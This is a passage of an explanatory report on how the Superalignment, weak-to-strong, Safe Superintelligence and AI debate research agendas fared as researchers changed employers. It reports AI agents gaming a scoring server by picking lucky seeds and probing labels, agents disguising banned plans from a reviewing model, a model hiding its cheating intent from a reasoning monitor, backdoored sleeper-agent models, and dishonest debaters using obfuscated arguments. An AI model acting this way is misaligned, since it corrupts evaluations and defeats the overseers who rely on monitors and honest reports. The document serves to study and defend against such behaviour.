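The student usually scores somewhere between its weak teacher and the ceiling. The researchers measured how far it got with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

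If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining. It has been trained on so much text that it can probably distinguish a cheerful review from an angry one, so the teacher's labels only need to identify that as the task. The risk is that the student instead learns to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

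Burns and colleagues used models with GPT-4's design whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Results varied greatly by task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About half, with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 and GPT-4 as the student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
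| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Going up in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on unlabelled data first |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions even where the teacher disagrees. It worked best when the gap between student and teacher was largest and sometimes did harm when the gap was small. To the researchers' surprise, larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. Large students could still overfit, though, and when the gap was wide, their accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as they learned the teacher's errors.

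Plain training on weak labels recovered little of the performance gap between the weak and strong models when the task was predicting which answer people will prefer. This was the weakest result and the one that matters most for current practice, because the rest of RLHF depends on that prediction. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without new methods. They presented their own fixes as proofs of concept, since none worked on every task.

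"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" explains why its experiment, in which a small model supervised GPT-4, may be too easy. GPT-4 learned from text written by people who could already do these tasks well, so in some sense it had already learned the right answers. No such text exists for superhuman work. A future model will also know a great deal about how people think, which may make it better at imitating a human supervisor's mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

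The setup works with any two models of unequal ability, and the team published its code. OpenAI also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers working on superhuman alignment. Other groups quickly took up the idea. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, gives a mathematical account of when it works. It identifies the weak teacher's quality and the choice of training objective as the main limits. It also warns against training the student for too long, which fits the overfitting the OpenAI team saw. OpenAI did not release the ChatGPT preference data, so outsiders could not repeat the hardest of the three tests on the same data.

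### Where the team went

About 25 people remained on the team when Leike resigned. OpenAI told them it was disbanding the group and assigned them to other work in the company. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described this as folding the researchers into its wider research organization. John Schulman led OpenAI's alignment research until he too left for Anthropic that August.

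Leike announced his move to Anthropic on 28 May 2024, eleven days after publicly criticizing OpenAI. He wrote that his new team would work on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research", which is close to a summary of the Superalignment plan he brought from OpenAI.

The weak-to-strong paper had twelve authors, who ended up at different organizations. Collin Burns, who had led the work on generalization, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner also went to Anthropic. Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar stayed at OpenAI and kept publishing on related questions. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. The Information reported that OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks in April 2024, before it dissolved the team. Aschenbrenner disputes that account and says he had shared a harmless planning document with outside researchers for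 comment. He later started an investment fund.

Leike was still publishing at Anthropic in April 2026, when he was listed last, usually the senior author's position, on a study of automating alignment research. By September 2026 Evan Hubinger was leading alignment science at the company, so Leike may no longer manage all of the work he began there. Kirchner was still at Anthropic in August 2026.

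Anthropic was already working on related problems when the agenda arrived. Its researchers had published on scalable oversight in 2022. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave badly when given a secret trigger, and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This was close to OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models deliberately. In his 2023 interview with Filan, Leike had said that people at Anthropic and DeepMind were working on much the same problems. He worried that the labs were duplicating effort, but thought that separate attempts also protected the field from groupthink. Anthropic would probably have published some of its later work without him.

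### What the agenda produced at Anthropic

In June 2025 a group that included Leike and Burns published a method that needs no weak teacher. A pretrained model labels the examples itself, and the method searches for a set of mutually consistent labels, each of which the model can predict from the others. On several tasks, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. The researchers also used the method to train a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, that did better than a counterpart trained with human supervision. The method fails when the model has no clear concept of what the researchers want, for instance if they have an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun.

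The automated researcher, the central part of the 2023 plan, appeared in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues assigned the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings, code storage, and a server that returned a PGR score for its predictions. The researchers gave each copy a loosely different direction and otherwise left it alone. The teacher and student were small open-weight Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

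Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in compute and model use. The agents did much better with starting directions. Without them, they soon converged on similar ideas and recovered only about three times as much of the gap as the researchers had.

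The 0.97 figure overstates what the agents achieved. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, which the researchers acknowledge in effect let them tune their methods to the test. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others found the correct labels by flipping one answer at a time and watching the score. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had foreseen none of these tricks, and they say that capping submissions at any practical limit did not stop them. The human baseline was also modest, since the two people worked far fewer hours than the agents and only adjusted existing methods.

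A better test of the agents' ideas is how they perform on tasks they were not developed for. The researchers applied the two strongest methods to such tasks, changing only the settings. Anthropic's own summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, with the coding score still twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the coding results worse.

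The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and real preference data. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but in the full study it scored 0.78 on the small models, well below the best. The method estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong about each example, combines that estimate with the strong model's own prediction, and retrains the strong model on the corrected labels. On the production data, the strong model's predictions gave too little signal to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting those predictions was too crude and that a richer method might work. The result resembles one from 2023, when weak-to-strong training also did worst on preference data from a company's own chatbot.

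Joe Benton, who later moved to METR, was among the authors of this study.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner went from studying one puzzle to studying ten kinds of bad behaviour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up as a short paper before seeing any results, train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one processor, and receive a score.

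The score resembles PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect result. It measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and that ceiling a method closes. If a model answers honestly in 40% of test cases and training raises that to 88%, the method has closed 80% of the gap. The researchers combined three to five tests for each failure so that a method scored zero if even one of them showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

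The best methods covered between 26% of the distance (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task's scoring), with deception at 82%. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because it favoured the agents, whose result was the best of about 150 attempts, while the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

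One trial came close to the situation the Superalignment team had in mind. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The two models were also almost equal in general capability, with 156 and 158 points on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI can align a much more capable one.

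A second copy of Opus 4.8 checked the agents' work for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. A few had disguised banned plans to get them past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

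Both 2026 studies automate research whose results can be scored numerically. Chen and colleagues exclude work that is hard to supervise, citing Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automating such work is dangerous because mistaken human judgement lets the AI's errors through. Leike had focused on this hard-to-supervise work in 2023. Anthropic gives two reasons why the current results may help with it. If agents can try enough ideas, quantity may make up for poor judgement about which ones are promising. Researchers could also use better weak-to-strong methods to train agents for tasks that nobody can score. The second reason depends on the methods carrying over to larger models and new tasks, and the main evidence on that so far is the failed trial on Sonnet 4.

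### What OpenAI kept doing

OpenAI kept publishing research on the same questions after it dissolved the team. In June 2024 it described CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that reviewers who used CriticGPT did better than those without it about 60% of the time. This was the kind of scalable oversight the Superalignment team had planned. Leike was a coauthor, so the work had begun before he left.

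The project closest to the weak-to-strong question came in March 2025, when Baker, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o read the written reasoning of a stronger model as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught the stronger model cheating far more often by reading its reasoning than by looking only at its actions. The researchers then penalized the stronger model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. It learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating, so punishing a model for what it admits may not make it honest. In December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession" stating whether it had broken its instructions, and rewarded the confession only for honesty.

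These projects show that OpenAI still has researchers working on the problem, but its leaders have distanced themselves from the wider programme. In an interview with The New Yorker, Altman said that much of traditional AI safety did not suit his "vibes". He added that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, according to Tech Brew, "That's not, like, a thing." The published papers are better evidence of what OpenAI's staff do than an offhand remark, but the remark suggests that the company no longer presents the work as a programme with a name and a goal.

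### How much survived

Anthropic still pursues the agenda's question, which meets the first test of survival, and has published on each strand of the original plan. In March 2025, for example, its researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it, and three succeeded. OpenAI has continued several strands without the aim that connected them. By the definitions used here, Anthropic has preserved the agenda and OpenAI has partly duplicated it.

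Of the agenda's leaders, Leike and Kirchner continued the work, while Sutskever, whose influence had protected it, went elsewhere. Publication has held up well, and the code for both 2026 studies is public.

The move looks worst when judged by scale. The 2023 experiments used models up to GPT-4, with compute differing by a factor of up to ten million. In the April 2026 study, the student had only eight times as many parameters as the teacher. Anthropic had larger models, but the researchers chose small ones because each training run took less than two hours, which let the agents try many ideas. One of the agenda's most striking results cost $18,000, which makes the compute dispute at OpenAI look less decisive than it did in 2024. But to learn that the method fails on a production model, the researchers needed access to one, which Anthropic had to provide.

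A frontier lab has also tried the results in its own training, which is the last of the five tests. Anthropic used them on Sonnet 4 and on an unfinished Opus 4.8, but neither study reports that a released model uses a method the agents found.

The four-year deadline, which falls in July 2027, remained with OpenAI. Leike told Filan in 2023 that if the team missed it, "we have to tell the public that we haven’t achieved our goal". OpenAI has since dissolved the team that would have had to make that announcement.

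## Is Safe Superintelligence continuing the research its founder led at OpenAI?

Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. His co-founders were Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, a venture capitalist who had earlier led AI work at Apple. Neither co-founder co-wrote the Superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper.

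OpenAI was refusing Sutskever's team compute, but he has not publicly given that as his reason for leaving. In his farewell message he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Like other farewells written before OpenAI gave up its equity clause, the message is weak evidence of what he really thought. His vote to fire Altman would have made it hard for him to stay whatever his team's budget.

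### One goal and one product

Safe Superintelligence says on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its founders called it a "straight-shot" lab, meaning it would pursue superintelligence directly without selling weaker systems first. They planned to develop capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They argued that having no product cycles would protect the research from short-term commercial pressure.

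The founders did not say how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy at least specified a pause in that case.

Gross, the first chief executive, left at the end of June 2025 and joined Meta, which had tried to buy SSI but was turned down by Sutskever. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy president. Gross's departure probably affected the company's fundraising more than its research, which Sutskever had directed from the start. By August 2026 SSI had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

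### Funding and compute

SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an investment of undisclosed size, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. These sums add up to $8 billion, the total that The Economist reported and Singh repeats in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* Globes gives $7 billion.

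Before the Nvidia deal, SSI had mainly used TPUs, the AI processors that Google designs, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor in SSI. The deal gives SSI access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of machines. SSI expects to have ten times as much compute within a year. It explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

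Sutskever defended SSI's smaller budget in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). SSI had raised $3 billion by then. He said rivals spend much of their larger sums on running models for customers and on the engineers and sales staff that products need, so the gap in research compute is narrower than it looks. Patel replied that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that rivals divide their compute among many projects.

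He also argued that it takes little compute to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, needed only two processors. The 2017 transformer paper used no more than 64 in any experiment, which he estimated were equal to about two of today's. Patel pointed out that other researchers adopted the transformer only after it had kept working at increasingly large scales. SSI's expansion fits both points, with a small budget for finding an idea and then a large one for confirming it.

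SSI almost certainly has more compute than OpenAI ever gave the Superalignment team. But SSI has to use its compute to develop an entire AI system, and nobody outside the company knows how much goes to safety.

### What Sutskever has said about the research

Sutskever thinks the basic weakness of today's models is that they generalize (apply what they have learned to new situations) far worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. This would explain why they score highly on hard tests but introduce a new bug when asked to fix one.

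Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain people's advantage in vision and movement by having equipped them with useful knowledge. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning.

One part of that may be a value function. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts a long task and learns nothing until it receives a score at the end. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, as when a chess player loses a piece and knows at once that the move was bad. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He recalled reading about a patient who lost his emotions to brain damage and then took hours to choose socks. But he expects value functions only to make training more efficient, and regards generalization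 as the deeper problem.

When Patel asked how to train a model to learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". His other public hints are even vaguer. For example, The Decoder quotes him as saying that the research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions".

He was more open about the kind of AI he wants to build. He compared it to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor, since it would not know how to do every job when the company released it. Current chatbots mostly lack this ability to keep learning after training, known as continual learning.

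In the same interview, he suggested that much of the difficulty of aligning superintelligence may come from unreliable generalization. If an AI learns human values in a fragile way, it may misapply them in new situations. He also favoured building an AI that cares about sentient life in general, but he did not describe a method for doing so or an experiment that would show whether it had worked.

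### Comparison with the Superalignment programme

| | Superalignment team | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Solve the main problems of controlling superintelligence by July 2027 | Build a safe superintelligence, with no public deadline |
| Builder of the powerful AI | OpenAI as a whole | The company itself |
| Main idea | An automated researcher that aligns more capable successors | AI that learns and generalizes as well as people do |
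| Supervision of work that people cannot check | Scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization | Unknown |
| Tests for misalignment | Automated searches for bad behaviour, and deliberately misaligned models | Unknown |
| Compute for safety | 20% promised, far less delivered | Unknown |
| Published research | Papers, code and grants to outsiders | None known |

The clearest link between Safe Superintelligence and Sutskever's research at OpenAI is generalization, the subject of the weak-to-strong paper he co-wrote. A model that learned as people do might cope better with a weak supervisor's flawed labels, because it would grasp what the supervisor meant. But it might also become better at predicting the supervisor's mistakes, the danger that Burns and colleagues warned about. Progress on generalization could therefore help with alignment, but researchers would have to test this.

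The two programmes otherwise differ considerably. Sutskever has not publicly presented an automated alignment researcher as SSI's plan. Continual learning also raises its own safety problem, because a model that keeps learning after release will soon differ from the one the lab tested. SSI may have worked on this problem, but it has not said so.

Safe Superintelligence does not claim to be continuing OpenAI's programme. Its joint announcement with NVIDIA (2026) describes two years of work on "a new research direction to unlock a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". On the public evidence, Sutskever kept the goal of Superalignment but changed the research agenda. Leike's group at Anthropic has a much better claim to be Superalignment's successor.

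### Secrecy and the tests of survival

SSI appears to have published no safety research as of late 2026. In August, *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that the company had released no research results in two years and that its website had long held little more than a mission statement and a recruitment notice. Singh's article of 22 October describes the company's aims and funding but mentions no model or paper.

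Public information about SSI's progress comes largely from its investors. In early August Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in the month Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested, said he had access to what he called the most important model release of the year, but did not name the company that made it. 机器之心 links his post to a rumour that a smaller lab had made a breakthrough in continual learning, but the person who passed on the rumour said it was unverified. Globes reports that outside experts credit SSI with a model that updates itself as it reads, but says it is far from certain that the company has built a safer model.

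Because SSI is secretive, outsiders can't apply most tests of whether its founder's research agenda survived. Sutskever still leads the work, and the company can afford large experiments, but outsiders have only its word on whether anyone there still pursues the question he worked on at OpenAI. Its website could read the same whether SSI had an excellent team working on oversight or had dropped the subject in 2025. Other labs also can't use SSI's results or find mistakes in them, as they could with those in the weak-to-strong paper.

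SSI has a serious case for working this way. Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces them to make difficult trade-offs, while a lab outside it can focus on research and come out when it is ready. He only hinted at another reason. If SSI has found a better way for machines to learn, publishing it would help companies with far more compute build more powerful AI, perhaps before anyone could make it safe. Because the founders treat safety and capabilities as one problem, they may be unable to publish their safety research without also revealing their capabilities research.

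That argument is weaker for tests and evaluations. SSI could publish a way of checking whether an AI's values hold up in unfamiliar situations without explaining how it trains its models. It could also let independent safety researchers review the work in confidence. It already does something similar for investors. Nvidia invested after what the joint announcement called "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Nvidia is well placed to judge whether an idea is worth more chips, but judging whether the result is safe takes different skills. Sutskever has hinted that a superintelligent AI might not be honest about its intentions, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist*. If he is right, the people who build such a system need others to check their conclusions.

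### Other new labs

SSI is one of many research start-ups, often called neolabs, that well-known researchers have founded after leaving large AI companies. The Economist, as cited by Singh, counted 29 founded in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Secrecy is therefore common among them, but SSI is an extreme case because it has released no products and published no code. If The Economist's total includes all of SSI's reported funding, SSI received about a third of the $23 billion.

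Most neolabs are not safety organizations. According to Axios, many were founded to work on areas their founders felt large companies had neglected, and safety is only one of these. Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, also came out of OpenAI. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, and it sells Tinker, a service for customizing AI models. In November 2026 it launched a model called Inkling 2 Small, listed the model's weaknesses, and said it would release the parameters once outside testers had checked its safety (The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*).

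NVIDIA has also invested in Thinking Machines and is to supply it with at least a gigawatt of Vera Rubin machines. Since NVIDIA backs both SSI, which does not publish, and Thinking Machines, which does, on similar terms, venture funding alone does not make a company secretive. What the company has to sell matters more. Thinking Machines gains customers when people try its models. SSI has no customers, and investors value it for ideas that its rivals do not have. Publishing those ideas would give away what the investors paid for. A nonprofit funded by grants does not have this problem.

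### What investors expect

Investors who value SSI at $32 billion, though it has no revenue, expect it to eventually earn a great deal or be sold to a company that will. SSI says that its investors are "aligned" with its goal, but it has not published any terms that would commit them to it. A safety programme can succeed by discovering that a promising design is too dangerous to build. That discovery could wipe out most of the SSI shareholders' investment, and the same shareholders would be deciding whether to fund the next round. Nvidia has a further interest because Globes expects SSI to repay its investment by buying its processors, in which case Nvidia would profit from larger experiments whatever they show about safety.

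If Safe Superintelligence were sold, the buyer would control its goal. Axios suggested that large companies may buy promising start-ups that run short of resources. Sutskever has already refused an offer from Meta, and Nvidia's money puts him under less pressure to accept another.

Globes also reports, without naming a source, that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product. He was already reconsidering the original plan in November 2025, when Patel asked whether SSI still meant to go straight to superintelligence and he answered "Maybe." He said the plan might change because the work could take longer than he had hoped and because the public benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. He added that over the past year he had come to see gradual release as more important, because even people who work on AI struggle to imagine what it will become.

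Patel made a stronger argument for early release, that aircraft and Linux became safer mostly through use, as engineers found and fixed failures. If SSI releases a model before it reaches superintelligence, it will have good safety reasons as well as commercial ones, and outsiders will struggle to tell which were decisive. They could at least test the model, but the company would also take on customers, competitors and launch dates, the pressures its founders set out to avoid.

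## How has research on debate between AIs fared across four employers?

Outsiders can follow research on debate far more easily than Sutskever's work at SSI, because Geoffrey Irving and his collaborators have published on it throughout his career. He proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018 and has since worked at DeepMind, UK AISI and the nonprofit Resolution. Where he has explained a move, he has not said that an employer withdrew support for his research. His career is therefore a good test of whether a researcher can take an agenda to new employers when no lab has dropped it.

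### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei looked for a way to use human feedback even when an answer has a flaw too subtle for people to notice. They proposed that AIs learn to expose flaws in each other's answers by playing a game.

1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the AI that said the most useful true thing.
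4. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses.

Suppose two AIs debate where someone should go on vacation, with one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to weigh beaches, prices and climate, because each AI raises only the point most likely to win, and the debate ends when one of them has no good reply. If both argue well, a short debate can settle a question that involves a huge number of considerations.

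Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI should have the best chance of winning when it answers honestly, because its opponent can attack a lie. Irving and colleagues regarded the claim as empirical and thought it might hold in some settings but not others.

### How a weak judge can check a hard answer

They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In place of the person they imagined a simple, fast program $H$ that reads the debate and decides who won. Without any help, $H$ can answer only easy questions. If one AI may submit evidence, $H$ can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed Sudoku. If a second AI may attack the evidence, $H$ can deal with harder questions still. The answer to question $q$ is then "yes" if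 the first AI has some statement $x$ that survives every possible reply $y$:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

With more rounds, $H$ can judge answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

One of the paper's examples is counting primes. There are six below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose a dishonest AI says there are seven, and the rules make it split its count in half at every step.

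1. It claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so its opponent disputes the second.
2. It claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. The opponent disputes the range from 12 to 15.
3. It claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. The opponent disputes 14 and 15.
4. It claims that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and the liar loses.

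The liar can choose where to hide the error but must hide it somewhere. The judge only adds small numbers and tests a single candidate. A range of a million numbers would take about 20 steps, and doubling the range adds one more.

Irving and colleagues presented these results as analogies only. The theorem assumes AIs with unlimited computing power, an assumption that later caused trouble.

They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six bright pixels of each digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Then two AIs that could see the whole digit each claimed a label, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The honest AI won 88.9% of these debates, even though the liar could try all nine wrong labels and needed only one of them to work. With four pixels,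 the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to commit to a label in advance, and without that rule the honest AI won only 74.4% of the six-pixel debates.

The experiment used a judge who knew less than the debaters as a substitute for one who reasoned less well, which is the real problem. Irving and colleagues did this deliberately because no AI at the time reasoned better than people on most tasks. Many later experiments used the same substitute.

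### Obfuscated arguments

The three authors soon worked at different organizations, Amodei at Anthropic, Christiano at the Alignment Research Center and Irving at DeepMind. Before then, OpenAI's Reflection team, which Irving led, had begun testing debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work from the second half of 2019, when Irving was still one of the main researchers. The team wanted to know whether a non-expert could get correct answers from experts who might be lying.

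The dishonest players found several ways to cheat, and the team changed the rules to stop them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers countered this with cross-examination. In a debate between AIs, the system would save a copy of the debater when it made the statement, and the opponent could question that copy, which would not know how the debate had continued. Any change of story would show up as a contradiction.

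They had no remedy for a more serious problem, which Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the bad one. A dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long argument that is correct, so the judge has trouble telling the two cases apart.

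Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, an enormous number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. To deny that it has prime factors, a dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and claims that no prime factor is smaller than $X$ and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but to say which, the honest debater would have to find out where the factors lie, a task far beyond any known computer. The 2018 theorem did not cover this situation because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the factors.

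Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause real trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied. The debater chooses a plausible subclaim that would help the false answer, argues for it, and repeats this until it has enough false subclaims to support almost anything.

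They concluded that debate might work only for arguments that are small relative to the compute used in training, and that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something because of long experience, yet unable to write out steps that a layperson could check.

Irving only commented on drafts of that report, though Barnes and Christiano credited him and others with raising the general problem years earlier. The human debates showed that a liar could often exploit this problem in ordinary language. OpenAI was still interested in debate when Irving left, since Barnes was still a researcher there when Filan (2021) interviewed her about it that April.

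### Theory at DeepMind

Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. His essays about his later moves do not explain why he left OpenAI. The main debate result from his time at DeepMind came near the end. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed part of the unrealistic assumption about computing power. Under the 2018 rules, an honest AI might need an exponential number of steps to win, a number that can double each time the problem gets slightly bigger. Under the new rules, it needs only a polynomial number, which grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest AI uses exponentially many. The new rules also cover AI systems whose behaviour is partly random.

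The new rules require the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge, which may be impossible. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had stayed at DeepMind, explained why in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* in June 2024. A computation that an AI can check in a few steps may be much too long for the AI to write out once each step has to make sense to a person. Researchers could avoid the writing by letting the debaters break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, but then obfuscated arguments become a problem again.

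### From a lab to a government institute

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at UK AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that safety was progressing too slowly relative to AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also thought that technical work connected to policy had even fewer experienced people than the rest of the field. All but one of the many people he asked for advice recommended the institute. He wrote that safety work in labs also speeds up AI, and that he had found this hard to live with day to day even where he thought the work justified.

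When he joined the institute, he expected to move away from technical safety research, which he thought fitted better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave, he called that view "a bad take". He now argued that only some of the work needs a lab, such as reinforcement learning at full scale or work that requires complete access to the internals of the newest models. He blamed his earlier opinion on lab researchers' habit of mistaking this part for all of safety research.

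At the institute, Irving first worked mostly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. In May 2025, he and colleagues there published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. It is about an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the results. The case for trusting such an AI depends on four claims.

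- Training has made the AI good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It stays honest while in use, because the company keeps training it.
- The company can tolerate the occasional error.

Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim, because an AI that excels at debate could win by hiding its mistakes. Irving and colleagues presented the case as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished argument.

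### A reply to obfuscated arguments

Irving worked on this objection at UK AISI with Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, who were both still at DeepMind. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gave the second AI an easier job than finding the flaw.

The first AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither AI can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that any probability is wrong, so the estimator wins.

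A simplified example shows why this helps. A false conclusion depends on 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being right, a fair estimate that the prover cannot improve on. But if the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 steps are right is only about 37%, so the argument fails.

The same rule can defeat an honest prover. If all 100 steps are correct, the argument depends on the difference between 99% and 100%, which may be too small for the prover to demonstrate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for arguments they call stable, whose conclusions do not change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. For example, a programmer can argue that code works by running many tests that are each imperfect evidence but are convincing together. The protocol rejects correct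 but unstable arguments because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. The researchers defend this as erring on the side of safety, and say people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements being exactly right.

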